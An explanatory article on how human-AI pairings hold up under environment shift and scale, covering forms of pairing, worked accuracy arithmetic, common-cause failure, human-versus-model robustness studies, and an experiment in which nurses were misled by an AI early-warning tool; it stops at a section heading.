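# Human-AI pairing and the reliability of the combined system when scale or environment changes

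## Pairing, brittleness and robustness: the terms and the arithmetic

Human-AI pairing is the arrangement that sets who sees what, who decides, and who can overrule whom when a person and an AI system share a task. Examples include a radiologist reading a scan with a computer's findings on the screen and a safety driver at the wheel of a self-driving car. The person (or people) and the AI system together make up the combined system, or the pair. A pair is measured by its joint result, which can be better or worse than either side would reach alone.

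A driver using satellite navigation is a familiar example of pairing. On most days the directions are better than the driver's own memory of the roads, and following them without much thought is sensible. Then the council closes a bridge, and the map does not yet show the closure. The directions sound the same as they did the day before. The driver sees the barrier in time and finds a way round only if she is watching the road and still knows the area well enough. And since thousands of cars carry the same map, they all arrive at the same bridge, and the only side road fills up.

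That example illustrates most of the subject. AI systems often fail suddenly when conditions differ from those their makers had in mind. People fail in other ways and at other times, and how the two are paired largely determines which of these failures affect the result.

### Brittle, robust, and how conditions change

A system is brittle if it performs well in familiar conditions but its performance drops sharply just outside them. *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) gives two everyday examples. Speech software can understand someone from New York City but fail on the same sentence in an Appalachian accent, and a computer vision program can fail to recognize a road sign behind a branch that any driver could make out. Such failures are a nuisance in a telephone menu but can be fatal in a car.

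A robust system keeps performing acceptably when conditions change. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, defines robustness in almost the same way. It defines reliability more narrowly, as performing as required for a given time under given conditions. A system can therefore be both reliable and brittle, running for years without a fault as long as conditions stay the same.

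An environment shift is a change in the inputs, or in what they mean, between the conditions a system was built for and those it meets. Write X for the inputs (scans, say) and Y for the right answers (ill or healthy). *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) starts from the identity P(X,Y) = P(Y|X)P(X) = P(X|Y)P(Y) and sorts shifts by the part that moves:

- Changed inputs, or covariate shift: P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. A hospital buys a new scanner, and the same tumour now produces a different-looking image.
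- Changed frequencies, or label shift: P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. An illness becomes rarer, though each case looks as it always did.
- Changed meaning, or concept shift (also concept drift): P(Y|X) changes. The same input now calls for a different answer.

A change in how common an illness is can change how often a screening program's flags are right, even if the program itself stays the same. Suppose a program flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones wherever it runs. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 are ill, it flags 90 ill people and 90 healthy ones, so a flag is right half the time. In a clinic where only 10 in 1,000 are ill, it flags 9 ill people and 99 healthy ones, so a flag is right one time in twelve. A doctor who learned at the first clinic how often a flag is right will misjudge flags at the second.

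*Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives an example of changed meaning. A model that learned to predict COVID-19 deaths from patients before vaccination would dangerously overestimate the risk once most people had been vaccinated. If the model has no record of who has been vaccinated, a patient's data may look the same as a year earlier even though the right prediction is different. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* calls this perhaps the hardest shift to adapt to, because models that learn from labelled examples are explicitly trained to estimate P(Y|X), which is what has changed. The shift is also hard for the person to notice, because there is no blurred image or strange accent to signal it. Larger and broader training has not removed the problem. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large general-purpose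 models, still lists occasional unacceptable errors under shift among their weaknesses.

"Scale" also has several meanings. It can mean the volume and speed of cases, the number of AI systems per person, or the number of pairs that use the same model. A call centre with twice the calls, a remote operator with forty vehicles instead of ten, and a thousand hospitals on one vendor's software have all scaled up, but each change strains a different part of the system.

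### Six forms of pairing

| Form | Who acts | Who checks | What the person must notice when the AI fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | A person decides every case, with the AI's recommendation in view | The same person, case by case | That this recommendation is wrong, though it looks like the good ones |
| Deferral | The AI decides the cases it keeps and hands the rest to a person | Nobody, for the cases the AI keeps | An odd change in the number or kind of cases handed over; the kept errors are out of sight |
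| Independent judgement | Person and AI each answer without seeing the other's answer | A rule combines the two, for instance by sending disagreements to a third person | Nothing about the AI; the first person must judge the case well, and the third must pick the right answer |
| Supervision with takeover | The machine acts | A person watches and must take over when it fails | That the machine is failing, early enough to take control |
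| Machine safety net | A person acts | The machine, which steps in only under narrow, stated conditions | That the machine has stepped in wrongly, or has not stepped in when it should |
| Review | The AI produces work, such as a text or a program | A person checks it before use | An error inside work that looks finished |

Real arrangements mix these. A bank may use deferral followed by advice, with software that approves small loans and passes the doubtful ones to a clerk along with a recommendation.

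The forms differ most in the last column, and the demand that advice places on the person is easy to underrate. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes research in which access to AI predictions did not, on average, improve radiologists' performance. The doctors often overrode the AI when it was confident, and often abandoned their own better judgements for its prediction when it was uncertain. The second habit is an example of over-reliance, which means accepting an AI output that the person alone would have correctly judged to be wrong. Making the final decision did not help these doctors much, because they could not tell when to overrule the AI.

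Deferral spares the person that problem but depends on calibration, the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. A well-calibrated system that reports 90% confidence on a thousand cases gets about 900 of them right. If a shift lowers the system's accuracy but not its confidence, the system keeps the cases that most need a person. In supervision with takeover, the person has little time to act, and even a correct diagnosis can come two seconds too late to help.

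### Why "pairing" and not "teaming"

Much of the literature refers to human-AI teams. Denning and Arquilla (2022), in *The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, prefer "pairing" and call the word "team" misleading because of how they think people and computers differ. People read context, meaning the large background of things so obvious that nobody states them. A computer works on whatever its designers have encoded and stored for fast retrieval. This makes it fast, but on their account it also limits the computer to what was encoded. A neural network (software that learns patterns from examples) does form its own rules, but these are fixed once training ends, and retraining is far too slow to help in the middle of a task. The network therefore cannot detect that someone is using it outside its proper context, or warn them.

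Denning and Arquilla's main example is the American drone strike of August 2021 in Afghanistan. An algorithm tagged a car approaching the airport as a likely suicide bomber, and a human operator authorised the strike, which killed a family trying to leave the country. News reports mentioned that the operator had a doubt. There was no time to look into it, so, they write, the algorithm's "judgment" in effect determined the outcome. The algorithm's output was formally advice to a person who made the decision, but the short decision window made the strike close to automatic.

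They draw four principles for designing a pair:

- Design for the differences. Give people the tasks that need a sense of context and give the machine the tasks that can be automated, bearing in mind that people easily misread a machine's signals at high tempo.
- Design to overcome human blindness and bias. A machine can search a huge number of possibilities and turn up one that no person would have considered, as the Go program AlphaGo did with a winning move that human players thought absurd.
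- Design to exploit simulations. The machine works out which futures follow from a set of assumptions, and people decide which of them they want.
- Test and evaluate relentlessly, under the conditions in which the system will operate, and do not assume that success in one context carries over to another.

Johnson and Vera (2019) take the opposite view in *No AI Is an Island*. They argue that developers should build AI systems with "teaming intelligence", a competence at working with others that should shape which capabilities they build and how. The dispute over the word reflects a disagreement about what machines could become able to do. If an AI system could reliably signal that it was outside familiar conditions, the last column of the table would be much less worrying, and "team" would be a more fitting word. Denning and Arquilla think no such machine is in sight. In their 2022 column,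 they forecast that neural networks were unlikely to perform at the level of human experts, but these machines have changed a good deal since then. The principles do not depend on that forecast. "Pairing" is also practical because it names an arrangement without crediting the machine with anything.

### Is AI especially brittle, or is everything?

In *Artificial Intelligence: Too Fragile to Fight?*, Jatho and Kroll (2022) argue that current AI is fragile at its foundations. They write for the US Navy, and their running example is a targeting system that an army general proposed. The general reasoned that if a gunner must recognise 90% of vehicles on flash cards to qualify, an algorithm could surely do better and leave the trigger to the human.

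They first reply that the flash cards measure the wrong thing. A person doing that job also works out why something might be a target, has a rough sense of how sure to be, and copes with unfamiliar scenes. A classifier matches patterns and gives an answer even when no known pattern applies. They add that training on one kind of image distortion, such as dirt on the lens, can bring a model up to human performance on that distortion but does nothing for the others. Opponents can also design inputs to confuse the software, called adversarial examples, which some researchers suspect are unavoidable with these methods. More sensors may not help either, since each new input complicates the opponent's task but also adds ways to deceive the system.

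Cummings offers a mechanism for this brittleness. Vision software builds an object up from lines and edges, and needs tens of thousands of examples to do it. People also work from the top down, so a driver who sees half a lane marking under snow can infer where the rest must run. Collecting more snowy pictures fixes only the software's problem with snow, and a new sensor or another kind of weather creates a new problem.

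Jatho and Kroll argue that keeping a person in the loop does not fix a fragile system, because human-machine teams are often fragile too. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. The ship's Aegis combat system had reassigned the airliner's old tracking number to a distant fighter jet. When someone asked about the old number, the operator correctly answered that it was a descending fighter, which helped lead the crew to fire on the airliner. Jatho and Kroll also give a hypothetical example in which a targeting system is right 98% of the time and a trained gunner 88%. They ask whether the gunner, under fire, would question the system or just pull the trigger. A gunner who no longer does the task unaided also loses the skill needed to catch the machine's mistakes, much as drivers who use satellite navigation lose their sense of direction.

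The two point to "cyborg chess" tournaments, in which weak players with computer aids outplayed both grandmasters and the best programs of the time, as evidence that pairing can work. They conclude that designers must test people and machines as one system.

The systems engineer David Woods uses "brittleness" for the rapid collapse of any system, AI or not, when events push it past its boundary. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2018), he holds that every system has such a boundary because resources are finite and the world changes. In Increment's interview *Dr. David D. Woods*, he describes an envelope within which a system succeeds and whose edges keep moving. People misjudge where the edges are, and systems are generally more brittle than those responsible for them realise. Woods calls the opposite of brittleness "graceful extensibility", the ability to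 stretch when something unexpected happens, as an emergency department does after a mass-casualty accident by calling in staff and changing its priorities.

On his account, one way systems break is through saturation, which matters especially for pairs. A system is saturated when current demands have used up its capacity to respond. It may still look normal because it is coping with those demands, but it has no capacity left for the next event.

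The two views lead to different advice. If Jatho and Kroll are right that the weakness is mainly in the AI, the first priority is to assign the right functions to people and maintain their skills. If Woods is right, the person and the pair also have limits, and a designer has to ask what happens when the AI reaches its limit and passes work to a person who is near theirs. Neither text settles which view is right. Several of the accidents in the naval essay, including the Vincennes and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, involved conventional automation rather than machine learning, so they are better evidence that pairs are fragile than that machine learning is. Woods's claim is hard to refute because it covers all systems. Experiments are needed to test whether AI is more brittle than people when both are given the same altered inputs.

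### A worked example

An example with invented numbers makes the difference between forms of pairing easier to see. An AI and a person answer a series of yes/no questions. In familiar conditions, the AI is right 95% of the time and the person 85%. After the environment changes, the AI is right 65% of the time and the person 80%. We assume for now that their errors are independent, meaning that the person is equally likely to get a question wrong whether or not the AI does.

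If the AI gives advice and the person always follows it, the pair scores 95% before the shift and 65% after it. Following the advice is the right policy before the shift, when it scores ten points higher than the person's own judgement would. After the shift it scores fifteen points lower, though the person may not notice any difference.

Now suppose the person and the AI judge independently, and every disagreement goes to a third person. Multiplying the pair's individual rates of right and wrong answers gives the share of cases for each combination. Before the shift, for example, both are wrong in 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0075 of cases. On a yes/no question, two wrong answers always match, so they are accepted without further review.

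| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 80.75% | 52% |
| Both wrong, and so in agreement | 0.75% | 7% |
| Disagreement, sent to the third person | 18.5% | 41% |

The share of cases where the person and the AI agree on a wrong answer rises from 0.75% to 7%. That is still far below the 35% that the AI now gets wrong, because most of its new errors lead to disagreements. If the third person is as accurate as the first, the whole arrangement is right about 96% of the time before the shift and 85% after it, better than either member alone in both cases. However, the third person's work more than doubles (bottom row).

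Whether people can handle the extra disagreements depends on human capacity, the number of cases they can handle properly in a given time. Suppose 1,000 cases arrive each day and the third person can handle 200. Before the shift there are 185 disagreements, so the third person can handle them all. After it there are 410. Suppose also that the organisation takes the AI's answer whenever nobody is free. This rule was reasonable in familiar conditions, where the AI was right in 77% of disagreements, but after the shift it is right in only 32%. The combined system then gets about 750 of the 1,000 cases right, fewer than the 800 the first person got right alone.

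So a pairing either passes on the AI's new errors or requires extra human work to deal with them. The engineering literature reaches the same conclusion. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) warns that brittle AI can force people to take on new functions unexpectedly, and finds little research on how to maintain a team's performance near the limits of the AI's competence. *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* (2023) adds that people may have neither the time nor the resources to step in, and attributes this to designers overestimating the AI when they first divided up the work.

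The example also shows why an average is a poor guide. If the shifted conditions hold on one day in fifty, a person who always follows the AI still scores 94.4% over the year, compared with 84.9% for someone who works alone. A reader couldn't tell from the yearly figure that on some days more than a third of the answers are wrong. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), a commentary by researchers who test such pairs, similarly criticizes current safety evaluations for assessing person and machine separately or reducing their collaboration to one average, both of which hide rare severe failures. It recommends testing the two together on cases where the AI performs well, moderately and badly, and examining each group separately.

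### Common-cause failure

The calculation assumed that failures are independent, which is often false. A common-cause failure is one event that makes several supposedly separate safeguards fail together. The term comes from engineering, where a designer might install two pumps or valves so that one can do the job if the other breaks. Electropedia's *common cause failures* (2015), an entry in the standard international vocabulary of electrical engineering, notes that such failures reduce the effectiveness of redundancy. Nuclear engineers track these failures, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) counts an event only if at least two components fail or degrade, close enough in time to endanger the system's task, through a single shared cause and a mechanism that couples them. University of Idaho's *Common cause failures*, a textbook chapter, lists vibration, heat, wrong calibration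 and poor maintenance as typical causes. It warns that a classical reliability model may dangerously underestimate risk because of such failures.

A person and an AI can also err for the same reason. Both may be looking at the same blurred image or have learned from the same outdated cases. Or the person may have seen the AI's answer first, in which case their judgements were never independent.

In the worst case for the worked example, after the shift the AI also gets wrong every question that the person gets wrong. The AI still scores 65% and the person 80%, but both are now wrong in 20% of cases instead of 7%, and they disagree in only 15% instead of 41%. The third person has fewer disagreements to settle than before the shift, when independent errors produced disagreement in 18.5% of cases, yet one answer in five goes out wrong with both judges' approval. A low disagreement rate can mean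 that conditions are good or that both judges are making the same mistakes.

Shared causes are also hard to see in advance. Woods (2025), in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, reports a re-analysis of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. It found that complex automation can hide couplings between its parts, so that backups designers meant to be separate behave like a single point of failure. Woods also cites the outage at Amazon's cloud service, AWS, on 20 October 2025, when one breakdown took down critical services for many organisations that had thought they were unrelated.

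The number of pairs that use the same model matters here. A hospital whose AI reader goes wrong can borrow staff from its neighbours for a week. But if the neighbours all run the same model and the same change reaches them together, every hospital goes from 185 disagreements to 410 on the same morning, and none has staff to spare.

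## How people and AI models each cope with altered images and text

In the worked example, one change in the environment lowers the AI's accuracy by thirty points and the person's by only five. Researchers can check an assumption like this by giving people and models the same altered inputs and scoring both. Most of this work uses photographs, because an experimenter can blur or scramble a photograph by a measured amount without changing what it shows. In the early experiments, people's accuracy fell much less than the models' did. The best models have since matched or beaten people on many of these tests, though they tend to get different images wrong than people do.

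### A new test set made the old way

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, and for years it was the standard test of image recognition. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), researchers built a second test set, ImageNetV2, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Image-recognition networks scored lower on the new photographs, even though the researchers had added no blur or noise. The researchers thought the most likely cause was a subtle difference in which pictures the human annotators had accepted.

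Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, tested whether people's accuracy would drop too. About a fifth of ImageNet photographs have more than one correct label (a picture of a desk may also show a keyboard and a mug), so three of the team first marked 182,597 different model predictions as right or wrong. Five people then practised on 3,000 other photographs, using a 400-page labelling guide. For the test, they labelled 1,000 photographs from each set, shuffled together.

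| | Original ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, a standard network | 84.2% | 75.7% | about 8 points |
| AdvProp, a stronger network | 93.6% | 88.3% | about 5 points |
| FixRes, trained on a billion Instagram images | 95.5% | 89.6% | about 6 points |
| Five trained people | 91.9% to 97.3% | 91.1% to 96.7% | under 1 point; one person gained half a point |

On the original photographs, FixRes scored higher than two of the five people. On the new ones it scored below all five, although the difference between it and the lowest-scoring person was within the margin of error. An organisation that had tested only on the original photographs would have concluded that the network was as accurate as a trained person. People had most trouble with animals, especially dog breeds. On the 590 categories of objects, the best person scored above 99% on both sets, while the best network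 scored 95% on the original set and 89% on the new one.

All five labellers co-wrote the study, and three had seen the test images during the earlier review. They did not look at the images for six months before training. The two who had never seen the images showed the same pattern, with drops of 0.9 and 0.7 points, so memory is unlikely to explain the result.

Part of the networks' drop may come from the scoring. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) compared 315 networks on the two sets and found that the gap narrowed noticeably when any valid label counted as correct. It concludes that the drop comes largely from accepting only one label per picture. But Shankar and colleagues had already accepted every valid label and still found drops of 5 to 8 points.

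Wrong labels can also make models look less accurate than they are. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) selected ImageNetV2 pictures that models tend to get wrong. On these, 36 other models averaged 23% accuracy, and 45% on those whose labels had passed a human check. That was still well below their 72% average on the whole set, so wrong labels explained only part of the models' poor results. *When does dough become a bagel?* found something similar on the original ImageNet, where the best models had reached about 97% accuracy. Nearly half of their supposed mistakes were not mistakes, but 40% were obviously wrong to human reviewers, so a person paired with a model has a good chance of catching them.

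### Distorted images, 2018 to 2025

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018) altered photographs by measured amounts in twelve ways, including blur, low contrast, rotation and several kinds of noise. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and clicked on one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or chair. Over 82,880 trials, people and three well-known networks did about equally well on minor colour changes. People did better on everything else, by a small margin for low contrast and a larger one for blur and rotation. The networks' mistakes were also concentrated in certain categories. Under strong noise, one network labelled almost every picture a bottle, while people's answers stayed spread across the categories.

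The same team then trained networks on distorted pictures. A network trained on one distortion beat people on that distortion by a wide margin, but the skill hardly carried over to other distortions. For example, salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise changes each pixel's brightness by a random amount. The two look much alike to people, but networks trained on every distortion except one of these two got only 11 to 14% right on the one left out. Guessing would get about 6% right, and a network trained on the missing noise got more than 70%. Cummings described the same failure with snow on the road.

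Three years later, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 sets of altered images in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. The best models now scored higher than people on 12 sets. People still did better on the other five: sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred pictures, and pictures that gave one object the surface texture of another. The largest gains came from more training data, up to 940 million images, rather than from better model designs. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples became more sensitive to ordinary distortions, and rotating a picture by 90 degrees cut their accuracy by 50%.

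Large sets of web pictures probably include blurred and noisy ones, so a model trained on them might score well on such images only because it has been trained on similar ones. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, therefore created six distortions that rarely occur on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other small pictures, one covers it with stickers, and one redraws it in bent vertical lines. Nineteen people completed 11,400 trials, with 2.5 seconds to view each picture and a cash bonus for good scores. The team tested 58 vision models, and also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024, on part of the material.

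On three of the six distortions, the best model and the best person performed about equally well. On the other three, including stickers, the best model won by a wide margin. The comparison somewhat favours the models because it picks the best of 58 models and the best of 19 people separately for each condition, whereas a hospital or warehouse will buy one model. Even a strong model could lose much of its accuracy. One that scored 99.8% on clean pictures scored 88.2% when a checkerboard covered the image, 45.2% on mosaics and 24.6% on stickers.

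### The better partner can change

Whether people or models do better can depend on how strong a distortion is. Under the vertical-lines distortion, people and the best models did about equally well overall, but people beat every model at the strongest setting. A rule such as "when in doubt, take the model's answer" could therefore add errors at severe settings even if it does no harm at mild ones.

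The better partner also changes as models improve. Phase noise scrambles how the fine and coarse patterns in a picture line up. People did slightly better than models on it in 2018, but by 2021 it was among the 12 sets on which models did better. Steyvers and colleagues chose this distortion in 2022 for ImageNet-16H, a dataset for studying human-AI pairs. According to *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), the dataset holds 32,431 human answers on 1,200 images at four noise levels, numbered 80, 95, 110 and 125. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) adds that it includes the predictions of five networks and results for pairs made up of two people, two machines, or one of each. The same picture becomes clearly harder as the noise rises, so researchers can compare the partners at each level rather than only on average.

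The person's behaviour can also shift. In one test on these data, *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* changed the human side from offering its two most likely labels to offering three. For an AI tuned to the earlier behaviour, this is an environment shift even though the pictures are the same.

### Equal scores, different errors

Two partners with the same accuracy can be worth a great deal to each other or almost nothing, depending on whether they fail on the same cases. Geirhos and colleagues measured this in 2021 with error consistency, written κ (kappa):

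κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement here means that both judges are right or both are wrong. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two judges with those accuracies if their errors were independent. Two judges who are each right 95% of the time agree on at least 90% of cases even if they never err on the same case, so raw agreement is a poor measure of whether their errors overlap. A κ of 0 means independent errors, as the worked example assumed, and a κ of 1 means that both fail on exactly the same cases.

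Li and colleagues found κ values from 0 to 0.4 between people and models. In the worked example, if κ is 0.4, the person and the AI are both wrong in about 15% of cases after the shift, compared with 7% if their errors were independent, and they disagree in about 25% of cases instead of 41%. The person would still contradict more than half of the AI's errors. The check works somewhat better in a task with 16 possible answers, because two wrong answers may differ.

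Models' errors resemble one another more than they resemble people's. In the 2021 experiment, most models made highly similar errors on sketches, even when their designs and training methods differed. The team suspects that models trained on similar data pick up the same shortcuts. A second model from another vendor may therefore be a weaker safeguard than it seems, and a person can add more to the pair than that model would, even if the person is no more accurate. A few models trained on very large datasets made more human-like errors on sketches, which would reduce the benefit of adding a person.

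### The same altered instructions for people and language models

A language model receives its task in words, so rewording the task changes the model's environment. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) gave people and models the same altered instructions for two tasks, rating how offensive a text is and naming the emotion in it. They reversed or shuffled the list of labels, misspelt, capitalised or replaced labels, added definitions, or asked for a confidence score. Five openly available models gave 100 answers for each combination of text and instruction. Ten people also answered each combination, and nobody saw more than one version of a task.

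The researchers measured how far the spread of answers differed from the spread under the original instruction, using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two are identical. People averaged 0.32 and the models 0.22. Ten answers give a much rougher picture than a hundred, so the human figure would be well above zero even if the wording had no effect, and the gap does not show that people are more brittle.

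The figure's variation across alterations is more informative, with a standard deviation of 0.03 for people and 0.14 for models. In the offensiveness task, adding the word "or" to the list of labels produced a figure of 0.10 for the model Mixtral-8x7B, and reversing the list produced 0.48. The same changes produced figures of 0.31 and 0.32 for people.

Replacing the labels with a different set significantly shifted people's answers in both tasks, as it did the models'. People were less affected than models by typing errors and reversed label order, as the paper's summary says, but its significance tests show that reversing the labels still shifted people's offensiveness ratings and that misspelt labels shifted their emotion ratings. Asking for a careful answer significantly changed people's emotion ratings but barely affected the models.

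These tasks have no single right answer, so the experiment measured changes in answers rather than errors. The models were modest, and the largest changed its answers least, so the figures may overstate how much a stronger model's answers would change. The finding about changed labels is the most useful for a human-AI pair. If a company rewrites the categories on its complaint form, the new form may be a common cause of changes in both the clerk's and the software's answers.

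### One model, two harnesses

The strongest current systems also depend on their surroundings in another way. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal. Its maker, the ARC Prize foundation, tested about 500 members of the public and reports that people can solve every game. The score compares the number of actions a player needs with the number that people needed, so a score of 60% does not mean that the player won 60% of the games.

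In September 2026 the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra inside two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that determines what the model receives, what it can remember and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores, by how much reasoning the testers allowed:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
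| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes for itself. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses a long history instead of losing it. With that memory, the reasoning setting hardly mattered.

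OpenAI had described the mechanism two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company reported that the official harness of the time discarded its older model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised the score of that model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in blaming the harness for a low score, but ARC Prize's runs with Astra also support its explanation.

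The model and the games were the same in both columns, so the 36-point gap at maximum effort comes from the software connecting them. An update to that software may therefore make an AI system a better or worse partner even if the model doesn't change. A test result applies to the whole system, so a buyer who installs the same model in other software needs to test it again.

A person who forgot their reasoning after each move would also play badly, and the human testers kept their memories, so the gap does not show that Astra breaks down in unfamiliar conditions. The 99.9% score is evidence that a model can cope with unfamiliar games, and in the adapter harness at maximum effort Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says that they do not represent the open-endedness of the real world and that it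 is not claiming Astra is AGI (artificial general intelligence). In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness.

### Time pressure and fatigue

A person's accuracy can fall while the inputs stay the same. Both Geirhos experiments showed each picture for only 200 milliseconds, to compare the networks with a person's first glance. The team wrote in the 2021 paper that people might do better with more time. The LAION-C experiment gave people more than ten times as long, and the best models still matched or beat them, though the distortions were different and the models were newer. The human lead was clearest among Shankar and colleagues' labellers, who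 spread 2,000 photographs over 28 days, or about 70 a day. They were also compared with older models, so these experiments cannot show how much of the lead was due to time.

None of these experiments set out to measure fatigue, and most of their designs kept it low. Laboratory participants worked in controlled conditions, and a typical participant in the instruction study finished in seven or eight minutes. Their scores describe rested, attentive people. A clerk in the ninth hour of a shift may do worse, and a designer who plans a night shift around laboratory figures is likely to expect too much of the people working it. Time pressure can also coincide with an environment shift, since an unusual day often brings more cases as well as stranger ones, and the person then becomes less reliable at the same time as the AI.

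### Inherently brittle, or brittle in fewer places?

The essays that call AI fragile at its foundations describe the networks of 2018 well. Geirhos and colleagues argued at the time that nobody can train a network on every possible distortion, because the number is unlimited. That is still true, but their argument also depends on a second premise, that training on some distortions helps little with others, and this premise has weakened. Models trained on huge and varied collections of images got better at distortions they had most likely never seen, and Astra learned games that came without instructions.

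The model that fell from 99.8% to 24.6% when stickers were added supports the view that brittleness is inherent and a new weakness always turns up. But people have such limits too. The LAION-C team tuned its distortions so that at the strongest setting either people or a standard model could do no better than guess. Woods says all systems have a boundary, so having one does not set AI apart. On this evidence, "brittle in fewer places than before" describes current models better than "inherently brittle", at least for recognising images and playing closed games. There is less evidence about concept shift, because the LAION-C distortions are designed not to change the right answer, and the other image tests don't change it either.

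Designers can no longer assume that a person will be steadier than an AI when conditions change, which is a common reason for pairing them. That assumption was fair for image recognition in 2018, but designers now have to test it for the particular model, task and kind of change. A better reason for pairing them is that people and models make different errors, so a person can help even where the model is more accurate on average. This works only if the person forms their own judgement and keeps the skill to do so. When a model fails less often, its remaining failures can also be harder to catch, because a person who rarely sees it fail has little reason to expect a failure.

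## Nurses with an AI early-warning tool

An early-warning tool uses a hospital patient's vital signs and laboratory results to predict how likely the patient is to need emergency care soon. The tool and the nurse form an advice pairing, in which the nurse sees the prediction and decides how worried to be. People and models tend to err on different cases, so a nurse could catch many of the tool's mistakes if she keeps her own judgment of the patient after seeing the prediction. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods tested whether nurses do this in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, which the journal *npj Digital Medicine* published in June 2025.

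### The experiment

The participants were 450 nursing students, most of them undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each worked through ten historical intensive-care cases as if monitoring the patients from a distance. Every case came with a display of the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and personal details, so the raw evidence was always in view. The researchers compared four versions:

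- the display alone, with no AI help
- the display with a predicted risk, a percentage for how likely the patient was to need emergency attention
- the display with AI annotations that highlighted the data relevant to the patient's condition
- the display with both the prediction and the annotations

Participants rated their concern for each patient on a scale that ran up to 10. Good performance meant giving high ratings to emergency patients and low ratings to non-emergency patients.

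In their commentary for AI Frontiers, the researchers write that nurses performed 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect, and adding them to the prediction made no significant difference.

These percentages measure the change in nurses' concern relative to how well they distinguished emergency patients from others without AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unaided nurses rate their concern at 7 on average for emergency patients and 3 for other patients, a gap of 4 points. On the plainest reading of the measure, a 60% gain is a shift of 2.4 points in the right direction, and a 100% loss is a shift of 4 points in the wrong one. With a 100% loss, a nurse who would have given an emergency patient a 7 gives a 3, the average for other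 patients. With a 120% loss, she gives a 2.2. A 100% loss doesn't mean that nurses made twice as many mistakes, and nobody can convert these percentages into a number of patients harmed.

### How the nurses lost their advantage

Neither the nurses nor the algorithm did better on every case. Nurses without AI easily handled some cases that the algorithm struggled with, which is the kind of complementary strength designers hope for when pairing the two. But when nurses saw misleading predictions on those same cases, they consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa. The pair therefore lacked a strength that the nurses had shown when tested separately.

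In the worked example, most of the AI's new errors led to disagreements because the human and the AI judged independently. A nurse who has already seen the algorithm's prediction is not judging independently, so the algorithm's error can lead the nurse to the same wrong answer. Measuring error consistency when nurses and the algorithm work separately would not reveal this, because the added overlap appears only when nurses see the predictions. Complementary strengths are therefore a reason to try a pairing, but they don't guarantee that the nurse and the algorithm will complement each other when they work together.

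Follow-on analyses by Morey, Rayo and Woods suggest that the nurses could not reliably recognise when a prediction was right or wrong. The researchers think the prediction changed how nurses thought about the patient, and they do not blame a lack of effort or a conscious decision to defer to the AI. The annotations sometimes highlighted data that did not support the prediction, which could have warned the nurses. But Rayo explains that the prediction, a solid red bar, "swept everything else away" (Ohio State University, *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, 2025).

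The experiment is large for its kind, with 462 participants compared with the same laboratory's usual 20 to 30. But it used only ten cases, so the extreme figures probably come from very few patients. The students took part through a course activity, and no patient's care was at stake. The analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience, but 12 licensed nurses are too few to establish how much protection experience offers. The experiment also measured how much damage a misleading prediction does, but not how often a tool on a real ward would make one.

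### Other experiments with wrong advice

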